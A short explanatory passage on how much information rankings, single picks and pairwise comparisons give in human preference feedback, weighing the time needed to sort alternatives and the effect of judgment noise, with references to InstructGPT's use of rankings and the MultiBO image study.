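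Rankings look much better than picks in this calculation because their information grows almost in proportion to the number of alternatives. But people also need time to order the alternatives. Sorting four items takes at least 4.6 pairwise judgments on average, and sorting ten takes at least 21.8, matching the maximum bits in the first table. If these judgments take up most of the time, a ranking of ten takes about 4.7 times as long as a ranking of four but provides only 3.7 times as much information. OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT to save time. Siivola and colleagues, however, consider full rankings laborious for large sets and sometimes impossible, for example when a company shows different versions of a web page to different visitors.

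Mistakes can cancel the advantage of larger sets even when time doesn't matter. The information in an answer is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level λ. For nearly tied alternatives, a pick among four is therefore no better than a pairwise answer if λ is 22% higher for the larger set. A ranking of four loses its advantage over a pairwise answer only when λ is nearly twice as high. If the set grows from four to ten, an increase in λ of less than 10% cancels the gain from picking among more alternatives, so slightly less careful choices could explain why MultiBO gained nothing from showing ten images instead of four.
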